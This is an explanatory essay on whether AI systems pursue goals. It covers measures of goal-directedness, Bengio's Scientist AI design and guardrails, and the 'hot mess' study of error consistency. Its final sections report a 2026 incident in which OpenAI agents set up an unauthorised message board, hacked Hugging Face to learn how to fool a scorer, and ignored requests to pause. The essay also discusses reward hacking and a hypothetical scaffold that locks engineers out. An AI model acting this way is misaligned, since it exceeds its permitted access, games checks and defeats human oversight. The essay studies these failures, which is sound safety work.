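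Other probes were used to detect plans. They identified the model's next step 42% of the time before it reasoned about its move and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, they identified the next five steps 7% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, although guesses based on the fact that routes often continue in a straight line would succeed more often than that. Accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next step.

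A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The agent's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The study shows that the model contains rough information about its goal and route, but not that it uses the information the probes found to choose its steps.

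### Measured against which goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes how well a system fits the formal model a researcher has chosen, and another model may fit equally well. *The Veto Variable* accepts that such scores are relative but argues that MEG answers this worry by making explicit which candidate goals the researcher has considered. Speed is also relative, and speed limits work because everyone measures it against the road. So whether researchers can agree on what to measure against matters more than whether the measures are relative.

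Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that searches every corner scores no higher than one that wanders at random. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell from its route whether it wanted to be swallowed. Neither case contradicts MacDermott and colleagues, who say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness, and so don't treat a score of zero as proof that a system has no goal. An experimenter can look for more evidence by putting the mouse where its choices matter.

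The later methods also help with such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory deal with them by comparing what a system does with what it is able to do. If probes like those in the maze study improve, researchers could recognise an agent that is looking for a goal in the wrong place.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or to keep another mouse from eating. CliffWorld contains a small example of the same problem, since the agent's behaviour fitted "reach the nearest target squares" as well as "reach the target". Everitt and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the goal in the prompt, which is reasonable for measuring obedience but doesn't help us find a goal that nobody stated. (Measuring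 how consistent a model's errors are from one attempt to the next avoids naming a goal, but for that reason can't identify one.)

For safety, the most important version of this problem is distinguishing goals that end with the task from the longer-term goals that scheming requires. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues helps a little. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its goal-directedness score for tomorrow must be at least as high as its score for next week, so researchers can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a week. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the system cares about anything later.

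Rajcic and Søgaard's third difficulty is that systems influence one another. If two mice compete for the cheese and one heads the wrong way, it may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer must consider what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. None of the experiments above involves a second agent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group.

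They also doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks, because different networks can pursue the same goal in entirely different ways. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect every network to store a goal in the same place. But both Xu and Rivera, and Arghal and colleagues, used activations rather than raw weights. The maze study also trained its probes on the same model it examined, and probes can work for one model without working for all of them.

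Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. They concede that future uses may differ from those simulated today. They are also open to the view that current measures are useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

### When the situation changes

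Even a researcher who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict its next choice. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an idealised AI system that always takes the action it expects to serve its goal best. They assume that the system has learned exactly how its actions turn out in its training environment, and that an observer sees the goal and the results.

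In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so the AI chooses B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. The AI might have either of two beliefs about how blood pressure and the treatments interact:

| | A helps in training | B helps in training | A helps with the second drug | B helps with the second drug |
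|---|---|---|---|---|
| First belief | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second belief | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. If it holds the first belief, it will give the new patients B, and if it holds the second, it will give them A. We couldn't tell which belief it holds by watching it in the original setting, however long we watched.

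Bellot and colleagues show how much an observer can still infer. In the example, the AI could believe that B's success rate for the new patients is as much as 40 percentage points lower than A's or as much as 80 points higher. If the whole range were above zero, the observer could be sure that the AI won't choose A. This is more likely when the new condition was common in training. Seeing the AI perform competently in several environments narrows the range further. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

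They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something slightly different from the intended goal. Suppose a patient who recovers by the doctors' measure has at least a 90% chance of also counting as recovered by the AI's standard. The range then widens to span from 64 points below to 82 points above. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards relate, the behaviour provides no information about the AI's choice.

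These results limit every measure that uses behaviour alone. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes a system only in the situations where they observe it. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the environment. Bellot and colleagues conclude that researchers need to find out how an AI system believes the world works. The maps in Arghal and colleagues' study are an early attempt at this, though a map of a grid is much simpler than a set of beliefs about cause and effect.

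### Could a score set a threshold?

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a scale that regulators and developers could use directly. Evaluators give a system 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities: having a stable purpose, foreseeing consequences, acting without being told to, keeping to a plan over time, and being consistent. The average score places the system at one of five levels, and higher levels call for stricter oversight. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI system that drafts contracts averages about 3.0. This puts it at the second-highest level, where a lawyer might have to approve its key clauses.

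An average can hide differences that matter. A system that scores 4 for purpose, foresight and consistency but 0 for initiative and persistence averages 2.4. It plans very well but acts only when asked. A system that scores 4 for initiative and persistence, 3 for purpose, 1 for consistency and 0 for foresight also averages 2.4, but it keeps acting on its own without foreseeing the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend choosing safeguards by the separate scores as well as the level, which would address much of this problem. However, they have not yet tested the scale in practice, they call its thresholds provisional, and they warn that a system might behave differently when evaluated.

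The other measures are no closer to supporting a threshold for a frontier model. MEG has no natural cut-off because its maximum depends on the number of decisions and options. Calculating it also requires running many different policies in the environment, which may be infeasible for a large system working on the internet. Everitt and colleagues' score has a fixed scale, but a weak model that fully uses its limited abilities scores 1, while a far more capable model that is slightly careless might score 0.8, so a limit on the score would restrict the weaker model instead of the more capable one. It would also penalise diligence, which customers pay for. And a system hiding its own goal could get a low score by putting little effort into the goal in the prompt.

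Regulators would also need an agreed set of tests. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that researchers still have no shared criteria for what counts as an agent and may use the word for systems with very different abilities.

For now, the measures are better suited to comparing models than to setting limits. A developer could run successive versions of a model on the same tasks, with the same tools and prompts, and look more closely if a new version persists much longer or takes more unexplained detours towards the same outcome. Everitt and colleagues think that firmly establishing their own measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. So far they have used only one domain, a world of blocks.

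## Can a very capable system be built without goals, and would it stay that way?

If a system's design ensured that it had no goals, nobody would need to measure its goal-directedness. Researchers have proposed such designs since at least 2012. Some critics doubt that a very capable system can lack goals. Others think it can, but expect agents to outcompete it in the market, or expect it to become an agent as soon as somebody connects it to a scaffold.

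### Advice without action

Karnofsky's tool AI advises people and leaves them to act. In his view, it has no desires, just as Google Maps has none, so he didn't think of it as a dangerous agent locked in a box and wanting to get out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation Karnofsky was criticising, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Google Maps is an unusually easy case. Drivers care about only a few features of a route, and programmers know how to display them. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of effects, so a tool that proposes one has to choose which effects to mention and how to explain them. If it chooses its explanation so that the user ends up with accurate beliefs about everything important, it already has a goal about what the user believes.

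Steven Byrnes, commenting on Shah's 2019 essay, suggested an oracle (a system that only answers questions) that would avoid this problem. It would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and output its best guess, without modelling how the answer would affect the person reading it. Byrnes argued that such a system could never be deceptive or manipulative, since both require modelling the effects of an answer. He added that building one was still an open problem.

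The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools are safer, they will lose to agents. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will be slower than one that doesn't. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose actions that improve their own thinking. A system that decides which data to study or how long to work on a hard question will learn more from the same computing power than one that studies whatever its designers supply.

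### Many short jobs

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* replaces the single superintelligent agent with a large collection of services. Some might translate or design circuits, and others would develop new services, so the collection could keep improving without any one system having a lasting goal. In Shah's example, a planning service has an hour to write a plan, and another service then has an hour to carry out the next step and leave instructions for whatever comes next.

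Shah notes that each service could still be goal-directed during its hour. The design removes the long-term goal that scheming requires, but the instructions can carry a goal from one hour to the next. Similarly, the group of models in the Lisbon example kept finding new routes although each model did a fixed job. Developers would have to examine the whole chain, and a chain that handles a year-long project may behave much like one agent that takes notes.

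The common-sense assistant on Shah's list would pursue whatever goal a user states, but it wouldn't interfere if the user wanted to change that goal, because it would understand that the user doesn't want it to. Shah suggests it could learn human norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values, since most people seem to infer norms very accurately. His list also includes "corrigible" systems, which accept correction. Either kind of system might change course to finish a task. It would then count as goal-directed under the definition used here, and any extra safety would come from how it responds to people.

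### Three parts of agency

The fullest current design for a system without goals comes from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates probabilities instead of acting. They argue that an AI system has to have three properties before people could lose control of it:

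- Affordances: the actions available to it. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are.
- Goal-directedness: a preference for some outcomes over others.
- Intelligence: knowledge, and the ability to reason with it.

On this view, removing any one of the three prevents most of the danger. For example, a narrow medical system may have goals but know too little about the world to escape control. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, and its design also limits its affordances to outputting probabilities. Bengio and colleagues limit both properties to have a backup if one limit fails.

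One way to identify goal-directedness is to look for an arbitrary preference. A classifier trained to give each label its correct probability has no preference among the labels, but it gains one if engineers artificially give one label twice as much weight. This definition is broader than the one used here, because it counts the lopsided classifier as goal-directed even though the classifier won't find another way to reach its favoured label when something blocks it. The definition is still useful to designers, who can check a training rule for places where it favours one outcome over another.

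Bengio and colleagues propose choosing scientific experiments without an agent, by ranking them on how much they would reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict the same result for an experiment, running it wouldn't help us decide between them. If they predict opposite results with certainty, running it would provide one bit of information. A separate network would learn to propose experiments that score well on this measure, without needing to prefer either theory, and people would perform or simulate them.

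### Recording who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed requirements for the core of the design, a predictor that answers questions with probabilities. "Disinterested" here means that the predictor has no stake in the effects of its answers.

A language model learns to continue texts, including ones in which people lie or try to save their own lives, and it may learn to imitate those motives. For Scientist AI, software would first convert most training texts into records of who said what and when. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts.

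Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record shows only that the company said so. The predictor has to treat "the product is safe" as one possible cause of the statement, alongside others such as the company's wish to sell the product.

Suppose the predictor starts with a 50% probability that the product is safe. The company would call the product safe with 95% probability if it were and 90% if it weren't, so its statement raises the probability only to 51%. An independent laboratory would call it safe with 90% probability if it were and 10% if it weren't, so a favourable report then raises the probability to about 90%. By contrast, a language model trained only to continue the company's documents would learn that "safe" is a likely next word.

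Such a calculation gives the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting estimate and the evidence. Scientist AI's predictor learns to approximate it for any question people can state clearly. For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes sets of statements that might account for the evidence. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages over several sets. People can read the statements to see what the answer depends on.

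### Training that ignores consequences

Developers must never let training depend on what happens after the predictor gives an answer. They fix the dataset in advance, and each update aims to bring the predictor closer to the posterior for that dataset. They can't reward an answer because a user liked it. They also can't release several versions and keep the most accurate one, because that could favour versions whose answers make the world easier to predict. If they later observe what an answer caused, they can add the observation to the data for a new training run, where it counts as ordinary evidence.

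The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. If a town asks what will happen when it publishes a flood warning, the predictor might estimate that 60% of residents will leave. Training corrects this estimate if it differs from what the evidence supports, but never makes a warning more likely because it would get people to leave. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry a plan from one question to the next.

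Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical condition called consequence-invariance. It applies to any two futures that are equally likely given the past, such as heads and tails in a fair coin toss next year. If the two are swapped everywhere, so that every question about heads becomes a question about tails, training must treat a predictor and its swapped version the same way. A rule that rewards predictors for bringing about heads violates this condition, because it would have to reward them equally for bringing about tails.

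The condition doesn't exclude every kind of steering. Suppose the swap exchanges positive and negative values of some quantity. The condition then rules out steering towards +10 from both sides, but it allows a predictor to steer towards zero, because that looks the same after the swap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify from a system's answers, so developers would have to build it into the training method.

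### Withholding risky answers

An honest answer can still be harmful, so Scientist AI includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the odds of a specified harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) both if the answer is released and if nobody receives it. If releasing the answer would raise the odds by more than a set amount, the system returns no prediction.

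Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the odds of harm by 20% or more, but releases one that raises them by 10%. If the odds start at 1 to 999 and a hundred such answers each multiply them by 1.1, they reach about 14 to 1. The safety argument therefore needs a separate assumption that even a perfect predictor's released answers would together keep the added risk below an overall limit.

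*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the scaffold also has to choose a forecast when several different ones would each come true if released. Bengio and colleagues require designers to write down the criteria for all the scaffold's choices so that others can audit them.

### What the safety theorem bounds

If training worked perfectly, the predictor would match the posterior, and its safety would depend only on whether the posterior and the guardrail were good enough. Real training stops short of this, so the theorem concerns the imperfect predictors that it might produce. It counts a predictor as dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than the overall limit. At every step of training,

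P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R and C are both defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short because training always leaves the predictor in some band, and in every band the chance of danger is at most C × R, but it is hard to show that C and R are small.

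Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors with similar training error would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

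They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the example is much less reassuring. A predictor that underestimates gradual psychological harm might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one flaw. If 1% of predictors had the flaw, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Dangerous predictors, they note, could be far more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training error.

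On C, they argue that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but such accidents are hard to rule out in a large network. Nobody can calculate C or R directly, but researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

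The theorem covers only dangers that arise within the predictor. It leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as misuse, adversarial questions and interactions among several predictors. It also classifies predictors as safe or dangerous using the posterior, so a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would count as safe even if it missed a hazard that left no sign in the data.

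### Could goals appear inside the predictor?

A common worry is that accuracy could itself become a goal. A system with the goal of predicting accurately for years would have reason to make the world more predictable, and perhaps to stop people from replacing it. Bengio and colleagues answer that their training never rewards such behaviour. This deals with the most obvious way a predictor could learn to steer the world, but a network might still develop an unintended goal that never affected its training score. They rely on the theorem for that case, and therefore on C and R.

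Bengio and colleagues had also argued in 2025 that a theory of the world containing a hidden agenda would need a longer description. The posterior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely before accounting for the evidence. They say that the threat of hidden agendas needs more research. The argument also concerns the ideal posterior, which a trained network only approximates.

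The predictor also may not learn the difference between a claim and a fact. Outside mathematics and science, most of its training data would record what people said, so it might treat "this is true" as meaning "people say this". That would bring back the imitation that the design is meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor has to consider whether each claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it, and that one fact can explain many separate claims. They accept that researchers will have to test whether this works.

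A network might also contain beliefs that it never expresses in words. The Explainer helps, because its statements have to contribute to accurate predictions, but Bengio and colleagues say it only partly solves the problem.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared Scientist AI with six other approaches to making AI safe. They looked at seven conditions in which such approaches might fail. They judged that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's answers, avoids two, and that Scientist AI clearly avoids four, including early deception, which they think arguably requires agency. But they also say that agency might emerge "almost inevitably" in sufficiently capable systems, and that a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it more tools.

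The case for a capable system without goals is strong in principle. The ideal posterior would answer any clear question as well as the evidence allows, and it has no preference about what happens next. It is much less certain that engineers can approximate it closely enough. The 2026 paper specifies what the software that converts texts into claims must do, but it provides no finished algorithm and reports no experiments with a trained predictor.

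### From forecasts to actions

Suppose a capable predictor can be built without goals, and a company uses it to keep a website running. A scaffold lists possible actions, gets the predictor's estimate of how likely the site is to stay up after each, carries out the action with the highest estimate, and includes the result in the next query. The predictor estimates a 97% chance if the company's engineers keep their access and 99% if the scaffold locks them out, because engineers sometimes break things. The scaffold therefore locks them out, even though both forecasts may be unbiased.

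The predictor has no goal, but the combined system does, and it has found an instrumental subgoal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that such risks could return whenever people ask for plans. The guardrail would help if the designers had specified loss of human oversight as a harm, which is one of the examples in the 2026 paper, and if the guardrail recognised this lockout as a case of it.

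Much simpler reasoning systems can also lead to goal-directed behaviour. One commenter on Shah's essay suggested that a program that only proves or disproves statements is the clearest example of AI without goals. Shah agreed, but said that if someone asks the program which action would maximise some quantity and then acts on the answer, the resulting behaviour is goal-directed.

Nate Soares makes a more general argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). Long projects rarely go to plan, so a system that completes them has to notice each time something goes wrong and find another way to the same result. Soares means little more than this by "wanting", and doesn't claim that the system has feelings. If he is right, we shouldn't expect AI systems to become good at long, unfamiliar projects without also coming to behave as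 if they want things.

Soares's "wanting" is very close to the definition of goal-directedness used here, so his conclusion is hard to deny for whatever system completes the project. But it leaves open which part of that system holds the goal. Scientist AI's designers want to put the goal in the scaffold, where people can read and change it. That would be an advantage over a goal hidden among billions of weights. Putting the goal there wouldn't prevent the lockout, though, because the goal of keeping the website running was already visible.

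Reinforcement learning on results makes it more likely that the goal will end up in the weights. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests. If a library is missing, only attempts that get round the problem succeed, so training strengthens whatever produced them. If getting round a permission check also leads to success, training strengthens that too. Developers still have good reason to use this method because it can make a system much more capable, as it did with AlphaGo's imitation network.

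Scientist AI's rules forbid training the predictor in this way, but the company that owns it could break them with what looks like an ordinary product improvement, such as adjusting the predictor's weights according to whether customers got good results from its advice. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on such feedback would put the predictor outside the setting they analyse and bring back the pressure towards steering that their design tries to remove.

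### What customers pay for

Wei Dai told Shah that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", while developers of the alternatives have to solve efficiency and safety at the same time. Shah replied that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it seems. If developers could be convinced of this, the alternatives wouldn't have to perform quite as well. But a company that deploys a risky agent keeps the profits while everyone shares the risk, so convincing it of the danger may not be enough. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the race to build AI agents with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both sides risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. They see global coordination as the only way out of such a race.

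Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up by choosing a safer design. A rule that nobody may build anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would be safe, but many developers would ignore it because the tax would be so high. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinarily trained models for the foreseeable future. They doubt that private companies will pay for it, but think publicly funded projects might.

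Bengio and colleagues argue that the design need not be weaker. Converting texts into claims adds information about their sources and removes nothing, so in principle the predictor could learn everything a language model learns from the same data. However, they plan to train it from scratch rather than start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to pay for a very large training run before knowing how well the method works at that scale.

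Lu and Bengio wrote in 2026 that AI is shifting from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to achieve it. One of their examples is an Australian who used a personal agent to deal with a gym's waiting list, so people already use agents for mundane tasks. These examples support Gwern's prediction that people would want AI to do the work as well as advise on it, though they don't show what share of AI spending goes to agents.

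Supporters of Scientist AI have adapted to this demand. Lu and Bengio describe a system in which a scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates what each action would do. If the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates whether the patch would fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

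If the predictor supervises agents, it doesn't have to outperform them, and companies might buy it so they can use agents for riskier work. But the 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, which makes the guardrail expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone who had such a guardrail would still use the untrusted agent. One answer is that the agent may be better at long tasks, since its developers can train it on results.

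A predictor without goals is therefore more likely to succeed as a component of agents than as a replacement for them. Even then, its owner would have to resist training it on results, and customers would have to keep using it as a guardrail when it blocked profitable actions, though competition gives them both reasons not to. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technical measures alone cannot prevent people from misusing a Scientist AI or turning it into an agent, and also called for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

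## Do the failures of today's AI agents look like the pursuit of goals?

Companies already run many agents built on models trained by rewarding results, so we can check the arguments about goals against how these agents fail. If an agent is goal-directed and misaligned, repeated runs should lead towards the same unwanted outcome, perhaps by different routes. If each run leads to a different bad outcome, a goal doesn't explain the failures well, and rules written with goals in mind may miss much of the harm.

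Evidence for both views appeared in 2026. Early in the year, a study found that the errors of language models become less consistent when the models work for longer. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for several days towards a result that nobody at the company wanted.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

The study grew out of an earlier objection by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who pointed out that familiar stories about AI takeover assume a superintelligent system will also be "supercoherent", meaning that it narrowly pursues a single goal. Humans are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they are often inconsistent and undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein called them "a hot mess" and suggested that AI might turn out the same way.

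To test this, Sohl-Dickstein's post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, non-human creatures, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. But people can mean several things by coherence. One forum commenter agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. A company can be badly organised in this sense and still pursue profit very effectively. A reply to the post suggests asking instead how much influence a system has on its environment.

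Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its answers vary but are right on average.

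Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and add up the squared differences. A model that always answers B differs from the right answer in two places, so its bias² is 2 and its variance is 0. For a model that picks all four options equally often, the average answer is 1/4 for each option, and

bias² = (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75

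Its variance is also 0.75, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The same calculation gives the last two rows of this table.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

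For multiple-choice questions, the study's main results use a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, but Hägele and colleagues found the same patterns with squared errors.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about AI risk, including one about being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

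They then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned or, for software, by how many actions it took. For every kind of task, errors were more scattered on the questions that took longer. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more scattered.

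Extra reasoning may not cause the scatter, though. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for unusually long because it has already started to go wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias (consistent error) shrank faster than their variance (scattered error). They seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to move toward it reliably.

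With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging E answers reduced the variance to roughly 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is less useful for agents, because an action such as sending an email can't be averaged with alternatives once the agent has taken it.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They did the research in summer 2025, and developers have since replaced all the commercial models they tested. Current agents also work for much longer. Their errors could be more scattered if errors still become more scattered with longer work, or less scattered if developers have trained the agents to notice and correct mistakes.

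### Does scatter mean that there is no goal?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence is little evidence about goals. It gives the example of a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. This model is almost always right, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A rock and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question both count as perfectly coherent.

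The last two rows of the table show how serious this problem is. Suppose a model makes one particular mistake with probability w and otherwise answers correctly. Its bias² is 2w² and its total error is 2w, so

error-incoherence = 1 − w

An agent that sabotaged one task in ten, always in the same way and for the same reason, would score 0.9 on this measure, compared with 0.93 for an agent whose mistakes were random slips. The measure can therefore distinguish a systematic failure from noise when the failure is common, but hardly at all when it is rare. Rare failures matter most in a system that people trust with important work.

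According to the same critique, the study basically assumes away deceptive schemers. A scheming system would answer correctly while it was pretending, so there would be few errors to measure.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which matters more for current agents. They divide bias into two parts. The first is the model's average departure from what training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate where developers specify a goal badly, since the other sources of error should shrink as models improve. Their software evaluation could miss this gap because it measures error by the tests a program fails. An agent that cheated and passed every test would appear to have made no error.

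### Why the Hugging Face agents kept going

OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the incident to the agents' refusal to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Some of the 198 may have no known solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Agents that used a very large amount of reasoning were the main participants.

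OpenAI had encouraged this persistence. According to *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), it had been training the main model involved to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, as mathematicians must with conjectures that have been unsolved for decades. It also sometimes gave models impossible tasks by accident. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test.

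Three outside researchers who examined the agents' records at OpenAI concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and would reject one obtained by cheating.

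The agents were wrong about the scorer. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had everything they needed, but their scores didn't improve because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer. Like the maze agent that seemed to have a faulty map, they could have been pursuing a goal competently with a mistaken picture of the world.

This is strong evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because the agents repeatedly changed their methods while still working toward a passing score. When having the answer didn't seem to be enough, they looked for a way to make it acceptable. When OpenAI rebuilt a damaged system and erased an earlier message board in the process, agents found a way to create another.

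Their behaviour was also very messy. Agents duplicated one another's work, got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task. Although OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, only about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. If there had been 20,000 agents, all attempting the same task, and joining the attack had been the only possible error, error-incoherence would be 1 − 700/20,000, or 0.965. A measure that treated the incident as almost pure noise would not capture what made it dangerous.

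### A task pursued too far, or goals of their own?

The simplest explanation is reward hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the incident this way, with solving the test questions as the reward. On this view, the agents pursued only the goal OpenAI had given them, but nobody had successfully taught them what limits to observe in pursuing it.

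Some people find this reassuring, because an agent that is trying too hard at its assigned task seems less alarming than one with plans of its own. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay written in July, argues that misalignment was always expected to work like this. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too is doing what someone told it to do. The essay predicts that training on tasks will instil several kinds of goal at once, including succeeding at the present task, repeating actions that helped before and gaining generally useful abilities.

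The essay describes a strange example of the second kind. GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 during about 5% of unrelated conversations. Training had apparently rewarded using the calculator. Nothing suggests that getting the sum was a goal of the model, so behaviour that reinforcement learning strengthens needn't serve a goal.

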